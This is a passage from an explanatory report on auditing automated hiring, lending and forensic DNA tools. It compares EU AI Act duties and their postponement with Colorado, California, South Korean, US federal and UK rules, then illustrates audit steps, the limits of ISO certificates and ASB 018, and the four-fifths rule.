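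Providers of ranking tools check their own systems with or without standards, so the standards will change only what they check. For biometric systems, the standards will also change who does the checking. Until standards or substitute specifications exist, every provider of a high-risk biometric system needs outside assessment by a notified body. Once they exist, a provider that applies them in full can assess itself. Finishing the standards will therefore reduce the outside assessment that the Act requires, which is reasonable only if the standards are precise enough for a provider to notice its own failures.

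### What the employers must do

The logistics firm and the hospital are deployers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out most of their duties. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Where they control the tool's input data, they must make sure the data suit its purpose. They must also monitor how the tool works, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think the tool presents a risk.

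An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A separate rule requires deployers to tell people, including job applicants, when a listed system makes or helps to make decisions about them. An applicant whom such a decision seriously affects can also ask the employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant could therefore learn that the tool gave her a low score, and perhaps why, but she could not tell from her own case whether it gives older applicants low scores in general.

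The hospital has two further duties because it is a public body. It must register its use of the tool in the EU database and may not use a tool that the provider has failed to register. It must also assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. This assessment describes how the hospital will use the tool and how often, which groups it could affect, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee it, and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong. The hospital sends the result to the market surveillance authority.

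Neither requirement applies to the logistics firm, even if it rejects ten times as many people. The assessment is mandatory for public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers don't have to do one. This seems a weakness in a law that treats hiring as one of its main concerns, since an unfair rejection does the same damage whether the employer is public or private.

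Even the hospital's assessment is a forecast by the organisation that wants to use the tool. A later auditor can use it to see what the hospital expected. The July amendment lets deployers refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it, and requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, to produce a template questionnaire. This should save work, although questionnaires also make it easier to complete an assessment without thinking.

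Under the same amendment, providers must still register exempt systems, but the entry is shorter. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the exemption justified or list the countries where they sell the system. The public database still shows which exemption each provider claims.

### After the sale

The provider's duties continue after its tool goes on the market. *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*, as reproduced by Springlex, requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the tool's lifetime.

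To do this well, the company needs the employers' hiring results. Under Article 72, the data "may be provided by deployers", but this wording doesn't require every employer to provide them. The company could require it in its contracts, but employers may resist sharing figures that could help someone sue them.

The Commission was originally going to prescribe a binding template for monitoring plans. Legislators replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin. They argued that this would let providers design monitoring to suit their own organisation. But without a binding template, two providers of hiring systems may collect figures that aren't comparable.

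Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a tool that ranks applicants can count. Discrimination is usually harder to notice than a death, because it may become visible only when someone compares hundreds of applicants by group, and a provider that never does so may find nothing to report.

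National market surveillance authorities have the strongest powers to inspect high-risk systems. They can demand full access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing. They can also obtain a system's source code when they need it to assess whether the system complies with the requirements and other methods have proved insufficient. Bodies that enforce equality law can request the documents through the market surveillance authority and, if these don't show whether that law was broken, ask it to organise a test of the system.

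The AI Office instead has exclusive responsibility for supervising the provider if the company that sells the ranking tool, or another company in its group, also developed the general-purpose model inside it. The Office may appoint independent external experts and auditors to assist with monitoring. This is the only provision of the Act under which an outside auditor, rather than a public official, might examine a hiring tool. But it is optional, and it does not cover a hiring company that builds on a model from outside its group.

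An investigation by any of these authorities could be an audit of a system's effects. The Act doesn't require them to investigate each product at regular intervals, so whether they investigate one will depend largely on complaints, incident reports and their own priorities. The provider must monitor its system continuously, but an authority might never use its power to examine a particular tool independently.

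### The delay and the argument about cost

The high-risk duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Accounts differ on when the EU adopted the amendment because the process had several steps. According to the Official Journal, the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council of member states approved the law on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the journal on 24 July, and entered into force on 27 July.

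The European Union justified the delay by the late arrival of standards and guidance and by slow progress in setting up national authorities. It argued that enforcing the duties on time would have raised companies' costs without good reason.

The new duties will apply to a system first sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's preamble, this rule covers a type and model of system, so selling a single copy in time is enough. If the company had sold its ranking tool to one customer in November 2027, it could still sell the same version to others in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, a deadline that would apply to the hospital but not to the logistics firm.

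Software companies update their products often, so the exception may not protect many of them for long. But it creates a poor incentive to leave old tools unchanged, since redesigning one to make it fairer could subject the provider to the full set of duties. A tool that drifts also stays exempt, because its design hasn't changed.

Companies complain that the requirements cost too much, but by the Commission's own figures the cost depends heavily on whether a company already has a quality management system. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the original proposal put the cost of compliance at about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The study behind the assessment estimated that a company without a quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one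 up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A large medical-device maker already has one, but a start-up with a single hiring product might not be able to afford it.

These estimates predate the final law, so they are a rough guide at best. The amendment describes the burden as "heavier than expected" but gives no new figure per system. To reduce this burden, it simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger ones, and lets most small and medium-sized companies simplify parts of their quality management.

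EU laws against discrimination and on data protection already apply to hiring software, so civil-society groups overstate the gap somewhat when they object that the delay leaves people unprotected while companies and governments continue to use the systems. Applicants have a right to equal treatment now. The delay mainly deprives them of evidence they could use to enforce it, because the AI Act does not yet oblige the provider to test for bias and keep logs, or the employer to tell applicants that a tool ranked them.

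The case for delay is strongest for requirements such as accuracy and representative data, where a company cannot tell what the law requires until a standard defines it. The amendment also postponed simpler duties, for which the case is much weaker. An employer does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses a ranking tool, or to put a trained person in charge of it.

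## How other governments tie duties to risk

In 2024, Colorado passed an AI law resembling the EU's, with a high-risk category and regular checks, but repealed it before it took effect. The replacement law gives people notice when software influences an important decision about them and a way to challenge that decision, but it doesn't require anyone to check the software for discrimination. Other governments combine checks and rights differently. The table compares them by what triggers the duties, what check the rules require, and who sees the results of the check.

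| Regime | Trigger | Required check | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 law (repealed) | AI is a substantial factor in an important decision | The deployer's own impact assessment and yearly review | The public, in summary; the attorney general, if the deployer finds discrimination |
| Colorado from 2027 | A tool's output materially influences an important decision | Human review of one decision, on request | The person affected |
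| California | A tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | The business's own risk assessment | The state privacy agency, if it asks |
| South Korea | A listed use could seriously affect life, safety or rights | The company's own risk management | The ministry, if it investigates |
| US federal agencies | AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision | The agency's own tests and impact assessment | Mainly the agency |
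| United Kingdom | No general AI tier | Depends on the sector | Depends on the regulator |

None of these regimes routinely requires an independent audit of a private company's hiring tool.

### Colorado's first law

Colorado's 2024 law applied to "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans and health care. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

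The law presumed that an employer had used reasonable care if it took certain steps. It had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment, and review each high-risk system for discrimination every year. If it discovered discrimination, it had 90 days to inform the attorney general. It also had to publish a summary of the systems it used, let people correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review "if technically feasible". The trade publication HR Dive says employers had to repeat the impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any modification.

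An employer could do all this checking itself, but someone would still have had to check once a year whether a ranking tool was treating groups of applicants differently. As with incident reports in the EU, an employer that checked less carefully would have less to report.

### From delay to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reports. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025, Polis signed an act that moved the date to 30 June 2026, according to a timeline by GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor.

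On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI discrimination law. It argued, among other things, that the law was too vague, burdened trade between states and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reports that xAI specifically objected to the law's definition of discrimination because it exempted different treatment intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the department claimed the law would force developers to discriminate by race, sex and religion.

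The legislature replaced the law before any court had ruled on these arguments. Polis signed the repeal on 14 May 2026, after both houses passed it by large majorities. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" and told reporters he had perhaps been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

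The main argument for the change was cost. In *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, a law firm's analysis, Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026) report that critics called the old requirements unworkable and said they would burden smaller companies most. Levi and Ghaemmaghami think federal and industry pressure probably led to the repeal. That pressure may explain how far the legislature went, but Polis had asked for a simpler law almost two years before xAI sued.

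### What replaces it

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services, although many insurers and health care organisations are largely exempt. A tool "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

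The law would normally cover a tool that ranks job applicants but not one that only schedules interviews. It also excludes advertising, so it does not cover software that chooses who sees a job advert, although the European Commission treats that use as high-risk.

In Colorado, an employer that uses such a tool must notify applicants, and a prominent link near the application form is enough. If the employer rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain how the applicant can find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the tool used.

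She can then correct factual errors, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and may not default to the tool's output.

The 2024 law already included human review where technically feasible, although Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe it as new. Employers may find the new condition easier to use as an excuse for denying review, since a review can be feasible and still cost more than they want to spend. Colorado's first law therefore had both checks and rights, and the second mostly keeps the rights rather than exchanging checks for them.

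Developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and warn them of important updates. Developers and deployers must both keep records for three years, whereas the EU requires logs to be kept for six months. But the records only have to show compliance with the law, which doesn't require anyone to compare how often a tool selects older and younger applicants.

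Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first allow 60 days to fix a problem if a fix seems possible, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. Legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That could pay for answering some complaints but is unlikely to cover examining hiring software across the state.

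Colorado's law is stronger on lawsuits. People can still sue under existing discrimination laws, and complying with the new duties is no defence. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and a contract between the two can't shift the cost of one party's discrimination onto the other. A vendor in Workday's position could be liable in Colorado if an employer used its tool as intended and the tool materially influenced an unlawful rejection.

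### The dispute over Colorado's rules

Much depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January. His office published a draft in August and a revised one on 6 October, then held a hearing on 26 October. The hardest problem is telling whether a recruiter relied on a score or merely agreed with it.

The October draft presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the applicant, the recruiter reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. An employer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion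 as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption.

Crenshaw is right about the logic, but somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and only the employer can record how its recruiters work. A rejected applicant could not prove that a recruiter had skimmed her CV after seeing a low score.

The draft would also let people obtain the final score or rank that a tool gave them. Crenshaw wants employers to disclose only the categories of data behind that result, because competitors or fraudsters might use scores to work out how a model operates. Access to scores would be particularly useful to outside auditors, since applicants could pool their scores and look for patterns that none of them could see alone.

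Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, calls the rules a positive step but warns that they leave deployers ways to evade responsibility. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. That promise reassures neither side. Crenshaw points out that it does not bind future enforcement, and an employer that discriminates through carelessness may conclude that it has little to fear.

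Enforcement may not start on time. While the lawsuit over Colorado's first law was pending, xAI and the state agreed to a pause, and a federal court barred the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the order, which also covers replacement laws passed in the same session. Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

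### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Justice Department's intervention was part of a wider campaign against state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. The order singled out Colorado for forcing models to "produce false results", according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

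This accusation assumes that a model has a truthful output for the law to distort. That assumption makes sense for a chatbot answering a factual question, but it is harder to apply to a ranking tool, whose scores depend on what its developer chose to predict.

The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement arguing that such a law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Its announcement still used Colorado's AI Act as the example, though Colorado had repealed the act seven weeks earlier. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that some observers had expected the agency to drop the idea once Colorado changed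 its law.

The administration cannot cancel a state law by executive order or policy statement alone. It needs a court to rule in its favor or Congress to legislate. Its campaign has so far worked mainly through pressure and delay, and the new rules in Colorado and California are still due to apply from 1 January.

### California's higher threshold

California's rules come from its privacy law. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), which compares California and Colorado, the rules cover only businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado has no such size limit.

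The bigger difference is how much the software must do to be covered. California's rules cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool is exempt if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer could therefore avoid the rules by giving recruiters the time and training to make real decisions, which would be a good result, or by just asserting that they already make them.

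Where California's rules apply, they give people more rights than Colorado's do. A business must explain the tool before using it, and either let people opt out or offer a human appeal. In hiring, an employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer can't know whether its tool meets that standard without evidence, so the exception gives it a reason to test.

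California also requires risk assessments, under state privacy agency regulations approved in 2025. Before a business automates a significant decision, it must weigh the privacy risks against the benefits. It has until the end of 2027 to assess uses already under way. In its regular filings to the agency, the business mostly confirms that it has done the assessments. The agency sees the findings only if it asks for the full document.

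### South Korea, US agencies and the UK

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. Its "high-impact" category covers listed uses that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. These include hiring, loan screening, medical devices and decisions about public services. Companies decide whether their systems qualify, but can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm their decision.

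A company with a high-impact system must manage its risks, arrange human supervision, keep documentation, and be able to explain the system's results as far as technically possible. It only has to try to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, though public bodies should favour products that have been assessed when they buy. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

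The US federal government requires more of its own agencies than it wants states to require of companies. A 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. It tells agencies to test such systems before use, monitor them afterwards, and offer people a way to appeal. Each system also needs an impact assessment, reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system.

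Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but each entry gives only the agency's own view of its system. Outsiders would need the test results to know whether the checks were any good.

The UK has no general high-risk tier. A 2023 government white paper set out five principles, including fairness and the ability to contest decisions, and left existing regulators to apply them. For a hiring tool, these are mainly the data protection and equality regulators. They know their own fields well, but nothing requires them to examine a particular product. In 2024 the data protection regulator audited several makers of recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. The audits required the companies' consent, so a company that wanted to hide a problem could have refused.

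The UK also relies on individual rights. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for organisations to fully automate important decisions, as long as they inform the people affected and let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

### What advance checks and individual rights can miss

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs through a ranking tool, half of them over forty. The tool recommends 100 of the 500 younger applicants and 70 of the 500 older ones, so the selection rates are 20% and 14%. The impact ratio is 0.7, which is below the four-fifths threshold and would justify a closer look.

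Under a system of individual rights, each of the 430 rejected older applicants could receive an accurate explanation. One might correct a wrong employment date, and another might persuade a reviewer to reconsider. But each file could look reasonable on its own, and no applicant has the figures for both groups.

The effect of a right to human review also depends on how many people use it. If all 830 rejected applicants asked for a review, the employer would lose much of the time the tool had saved. If only ten ask, the reviewer may correct ten decisions while the tool continues to rank everyone else the same way, because Colorado's law doesn't require the employer to fix the tool after a successful challenge.

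An advance check could reveal the gap before anyone loses a job, provided the test applicants resemble the real ones and the tester compares age groups. It would be much less likely to reveal that the tool had misread one nurse's foreign qualification. The nurse is the person most likely to notice that mistake, but she may never do so without an explanation and a right to correct it.

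## The steps of an audit

An auditor has to make several choices before calculating any gap between groups of applicants. AI audits have no official sequence of steps. Kun describes one with seven stages, from the discovery of harms to advocacy for change. Victor Ojewale and colleagues proposed it after interviewing experts and reviewing 435 auditing tools. It has no separate stage for discussing the findings with the organisation or for changing the system, though Kun considers both part of accountability.

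In a complete audit, auditors define what they are auditing, identify who could be harmed, set criteria, gather evidence, run tests, reach a judgment, report it and follow up. To illustrate each step, this section uses a fictional bank whose software scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to repay. The bank approves everyone who scores 70 or more and refuses everyone below 50. Loan officers decide the cases in between.

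### Auditing a loan system

The auditor first defines what the audit covers, which is version 3.2 of the software, the two cut-offs, and the officers' decisions, as the bank used them throughout 2025. The cut-offs are included because raising one from 70 to 75 would change who gets a loan without changing the model. A vague description such as "the bank's loan system" could lead an auditor to test the supplier's latest version, which may never have scored a real applicant. The auditor should also record what the audit leaves out. Davis and colleagues mention that auditors of the hiring company Pymetrics did this when they could examine only one of its products.

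Next, the auditor works out who could be harmed. The bank may refuse people who would have repaid, or lend to people who then fall into debt. Recent immigrants are especially at risk of refusal because they have short credit histories in the country. Debt advisers and rejected applicants could point this out, but an auditor who spoke only to the bank might hear mainly about unpaid loans.

The auditor sets the criteria before seeing the results, and must make them precise enough for the system to fail them. "High accuracy" is too vague, because almost any result could satisfy it. For the software, the auditor decides that predicted and actual repayment rates may differ by at most two percentage points, both for recent immigrants and for everyone else. For the officers, approval rates for the two groups may differ by at most five percentage points among applicants with similar scores. People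 could reasonably argue for other limits, so the auditor should explain why these were chosen.

The auditor then gathers the supplier's technical documentation, the bank's lending policy, logs of scores and decisions, and repayment records, as far as the bank and supplier allow. The auditor also interviews loan officers to learn about practices the documents don't record. Several say they refuse anyone who can't produce two years of local tax returns, a rule that isn't in the lending policy.

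In testing, the software did well. It predicted that 92% of the recent immigrants who received loans would keep up their payments for six months, and 91% did. For other borrowers, both figures were 94%. Nobody can check the predictions for people the bank refused. The officers did worse, approving 70% of the established residents whose cases reached them (1,120 of 1,600) but only 40% of the recent immigrants (160 of 400), although the two groups had similar scores. Statistical tests can show whether chance could explain this gap. An audit of only the software, whose data are the easiest to obtain, would miss it.

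Judging means comparing these results with the criteria and stating a verdict. The software passes, but the officers' decisions fail because a gap of 30 points is far above the limit of five. The unwritten tax rule is a likely cause of the gap. An auditor who avoids a verdict and calls the gap an "observation" leaves the bank to decide whether it matters.

The report should give the version, the dates, the criteria, the size of each group and every result, so that another auditor could repeat the work. A description such as "a varied sample of applicants" is too vague for that. Finally, the auditor returns after an agreed period to check whether officers have dropped the rule and whether the gap has closed, since a finding doesn't always lead to a correction.

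### Procedures, model and whole decision

The bank could have commissioned a narrower audit and received a better result.

| What the auditor examines | Main evidence | Result for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's procedures | Policies, training records, recorded reasons for refusals | Pass: officers have training and record a reason each time |
| The model | Predictions compared with repayments | Pass: predictions are accurate for both groups |
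| The whole decision process | Final decisions, and how officers reach them | Fail: officers refuse far more recent immigrants with similar scores |

All three results could be correct. An officer who writes "insufficient documents" has followed the procedure for recording reasons, and the model does not determine how the officer uses its score. The bank could mislead customers by publishing one of the first two results, which they might mistake for the third.

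The auditor could not discover the tax rule by measuring the bank's model, however precisely. Davis and colleagues looked for AI audits that cover the whole system, as aerospace audits do. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that examined how a system's parts, users and surroundings work together. The search also returned duplicates and papers about using AI to audit other things, so the roughly 1% they kept is not the share of AI audits that cover the whole system.

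According to the review, these faults occur in three places, and the loan system could fail at any of them. The first is between the parts of a single system. If the model is designed to use annual income but the bank's application form supplies monthly income, a well-paid applicant will look poor. The second is between the system and its surroundings, which include the loan officers. The third is between two AI systems, for example if a language model summarises bank statements for the scoring model and leaves out a regular source of income. In each case, both sides could pass when tested separately.

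Even the 58 selected documents often concentrated on the model. They assessed technical performance most often, in 69% of cases. Only 7% assessed oversight, meaning whether it is clear who has the authority to decide and whether they use it. One paper claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity (the share of real cancers it detects), which does little for a patient whose doctor ignores the warning. By contrast, an audit of a child protection tool examined whether social workers changed their own risk scores after seeing the algorithm's.

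About two-thirds of the documents proposed a method or discussed one in theory instead of applying an existing one, so the review is better evidence of what researchers think auditors should examine than of what whole-system audits achieve. Whole-system audits are also harder to do because they require access to staff as well as software, and often the cooperation of several companies. When a product was built on another company's general-purpose model, the two companies rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other.

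### What ISO certificates cover

A supplier of loan software may advertise its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. A management system consists of the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run its work. The standard, *Information technology - Artificial intelligence - Management system* (ISO/IEC, 2023), requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI to people and society, assign responsibilities, conduct internal audits and correct failures.

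The organisation makes most of the important choices. It decides which of its activities the management system covers, sets its own objectives, and defines which risks are acceptable. The standard lists controls, but the organisation may leave some out if it justifies this in writing, for instance because its risk assessment found them unnecessary. Its managers then approve the remaining risk.

A certification body checks all this from outside. The rules for these bodies are in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025). Auditors need technical competence in AI. A certification body may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections". These restrictions should prevent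 it from certifying procedures it helped to design.

But the certificate applies to the management system, so it gives little information about how often a particular product is wrong. Suppose one supplier lets its loan software misjudge up to 5% of applicants, and another allows up to 15%. If both measure their errors, keep records and act when they exceed their own limits, both could be certified, although the second allows three times as many mistakes. Product certification falls under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, though a management certificate can be part of the evidence.

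A certificate still has some value for the bank because it suggests that somebody at the supplier is responsible for monitoring the software and that there are records an auditor can request. The bank would have to ask for those records and then test the software to learn whether it works for the bank's own applicants.

### Five compliant audits of DNA software

A standard can also govern how to test one kind of product in one workplace. ASB 018, which the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020, does this for the DNA software used in American criminal cases. The software compares a sample from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA and produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if they did not.

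Each laboratory must run its own tests of the software before using it in real cases, and Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. In another, *United States v. Anderson* (2023), the court treated compliance with standards, including ASB's, as a reason to admit the evidence.

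The researchers analysed the five audit reports they could find in a public repository. All five concern STRmix, which its makers say 91 American laboratories use. Two are from New York City's medical examiner, and the others are from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County in Florida. The researchers turned each "shall" requirement in the standard into a yes-or-no question and accepted anything in a report that could count as a yes. All five reports complied on this permissive reading. The researchers then used the standard and its factsheet to work out what the drafters had wanted, and found that the reports fell short of this at every stage the researchers examined.

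The first gap was in the scope of the tests, which the drafters wanted to cover the software together with the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to a sample. The Maryland and Palm Beach laboratories instead gave the software the true number. In New York's 2021 audit, analysts underestimated the number of contributors to 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then missed some true contributors. According to the audit report, a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but the laboratory never tested this. The software's developer also appears to have done some or all of the testing for Colorado and for New York's earlier audit.

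The standard defines validation as testing against "predetermined specifications", but most of the reports didn't state any. Maryland's laboratory found that the software wrongly linked as many as 1.3% of non-contributors to a sample (false positives) and missed as many as 16% of true contributors. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not said what error rates it expected.

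The tests were often narrow. All five audits measured accuracy only on samples from one person, which are among the easiest to interpret, although the standard also considers simple two-person mixtures suitable. To test whether repeated runs gave consistent results, Maryland used one four-person sample, while New York's 2021 audit used eight samples with two to five contributors. None of the reports explained why its number of samples was enough.

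When the software made mistakes, the laboratories avoided judging it. New York's first report called false positives "not a failure of STRmix". Some laboratories chose to report likelihood ratios within a set range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, as inconclusive. This helps with weak results, but it doesn't stop a laboratory from using the software on the kinds of sample that produce a very high ratio for an innocent person.

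The reports also left out details that an outsider would need to check the reports' findings. For example, they described test samples as "varying" in their proportions of DNA but did not always give the range. One included a chart that showed several false positives but not the exact values.

The researchers traced these gaps to the standard's wording. The table gives examples, along with the least a laboratory could do to comply, as the researchers interpret the standard.

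| Wording in ASB 018 | The least a laboratory could do | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Discuss each one somewhere in the report | Any definition of an acceptable result |
| "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors | Change the number and see whether the ratio rises or falls | How much wrong numbers increase the error rate |
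| "perform sufficient studies" of variability | Test two samples that capture one source of variation | Any reason why two are enough |
| Test samples that represent the cases it intends to analyse | Claim that the software suits its purpose | A statement of which cases it intends to analyse |

The standard also splits related duties into separate items, so a laboratory can measure error rates in one experiment and vary the analyst's inputs in another without ever measuring how the inputs affect the errors. In other places the wording is too weak. The standard describes "limitations" as something audits determine, but doesn't define the word or require laboratories to state any. It uses "shall" for keeping records, but "it is incumbent upon" for making them useful to outsiders. One requirement is impossible to break because it limits a laboratory's tests to the conditions covered in "developmental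 validation", which the standard defines so broadly that it could include the laboratory's own tests.

This is strong evidence about the standard's wording but weaker evidence about what laboratories do. The researchers estimate that around 100 such reports should exist for STRmix, but they could find only five. Only Maryland's report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the audits predate it, so the standard can't have caused their faults. An accreditation body might also read the requirements more strictly. Still, the early audits support the researchers' most worrying point, that laboratories could comply with the new standard without changing what they were already doing.

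### How precise a standard should be

There are good reasons to word standards flexibly. Laboratories handle different samples with different equipment, so a fixed number of tests could be too many for one and too few for another. Auditors need room for judgement, and laboratories may ignore a standard that doesn't fit how they work. Similarly, a maximum gap in approval rates that suits a large bank could be meaningless for a small lender with only a dozen applicants from one of the groups being compared.

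Jin and colleagues accept much of this. They don't want ASB 018 to impose one error threshold on every laboratory or require them all to test five-person mixtures. They want each laboratory to state which samples it intends to analyse and what results it would accept, clearly enough that the software could fail to meet those criteria.

They advise people who write standards to set out what each stage of an audit should achieve, then work out the least someone could do to comply with the draft. If doing so little would defeat the purpose, the wording needs to be more specific about who does the work, what they must do at a minimum, and which steps have to come first. They also recommend involving people who won't have to follow the standard, such as defence lawyers and independent DNA experts, because laboratories have an interest in keeping it flexible.

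The EU's AI Act requires providers to set their own thresholds before testing, a step that ASB 018 lacks. A laboratory that followed the researchers' advice could still announce in advance that it would accept a false positive rate of 1.3%. But a defence lawyer could then ask in court why the laboratory considered that rate acceptable, whereas a report stating only that the software performed "as expected" is much harder to challenge.

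## Measuring errors and unequal treatment

An auditor comparing two groups usually starts with the rate at which a tool selects people from each. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's selection rate (40%) by the men's (50%) gives an impact ratio of 0.8, exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule. If one fewer woman had passed, the ratio would be 0.78, which is below the threshold.

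The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted with other US agencies. The guidelines apply it to race, sex and ethnic groups. A gap too small to break the rule can still count as evidence of adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A gap that does break the rule may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive attracted an unusual mix of applicants. The guidelines don't cover age discrimination, so the rule is only an informal benchmark for a claim like Mobley's.

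The rule uses the ratio between two groups' selection rates, which can give a different result from the difference between them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) treats the rule as a maximum difference of 20 percentage points. The tool in the earlier example, which selected 20% of younger applicants and 14% of older ones, would pass that test with a difference of six points, even though its impact ratio of 0.7 fails the rule. The ratio also depends on which result the auditor counts. If a tool passes 95% of men and 85% of women, its impact ratio of 0.89 satisfies the rule, but it rejects women three times as often as men.

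An auditor of a tool that scores people must also choose a cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 scores belong to 15 men and 5 women. The impact ratio is 1 at the median, the cut-off in New York City's law, but 0.33 for a recruiter who interviews only the top 20.

The rule may soon lose its official backing. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The department argues that they made employers liable for unequal results regardless of whether the employers likely intended to discriminate, and so pushed them to discriminate by race. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes a plan to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate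 Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review. Applicants can still sue under the Civil Rights Act over a selection method that disadvantages one group without good reason.

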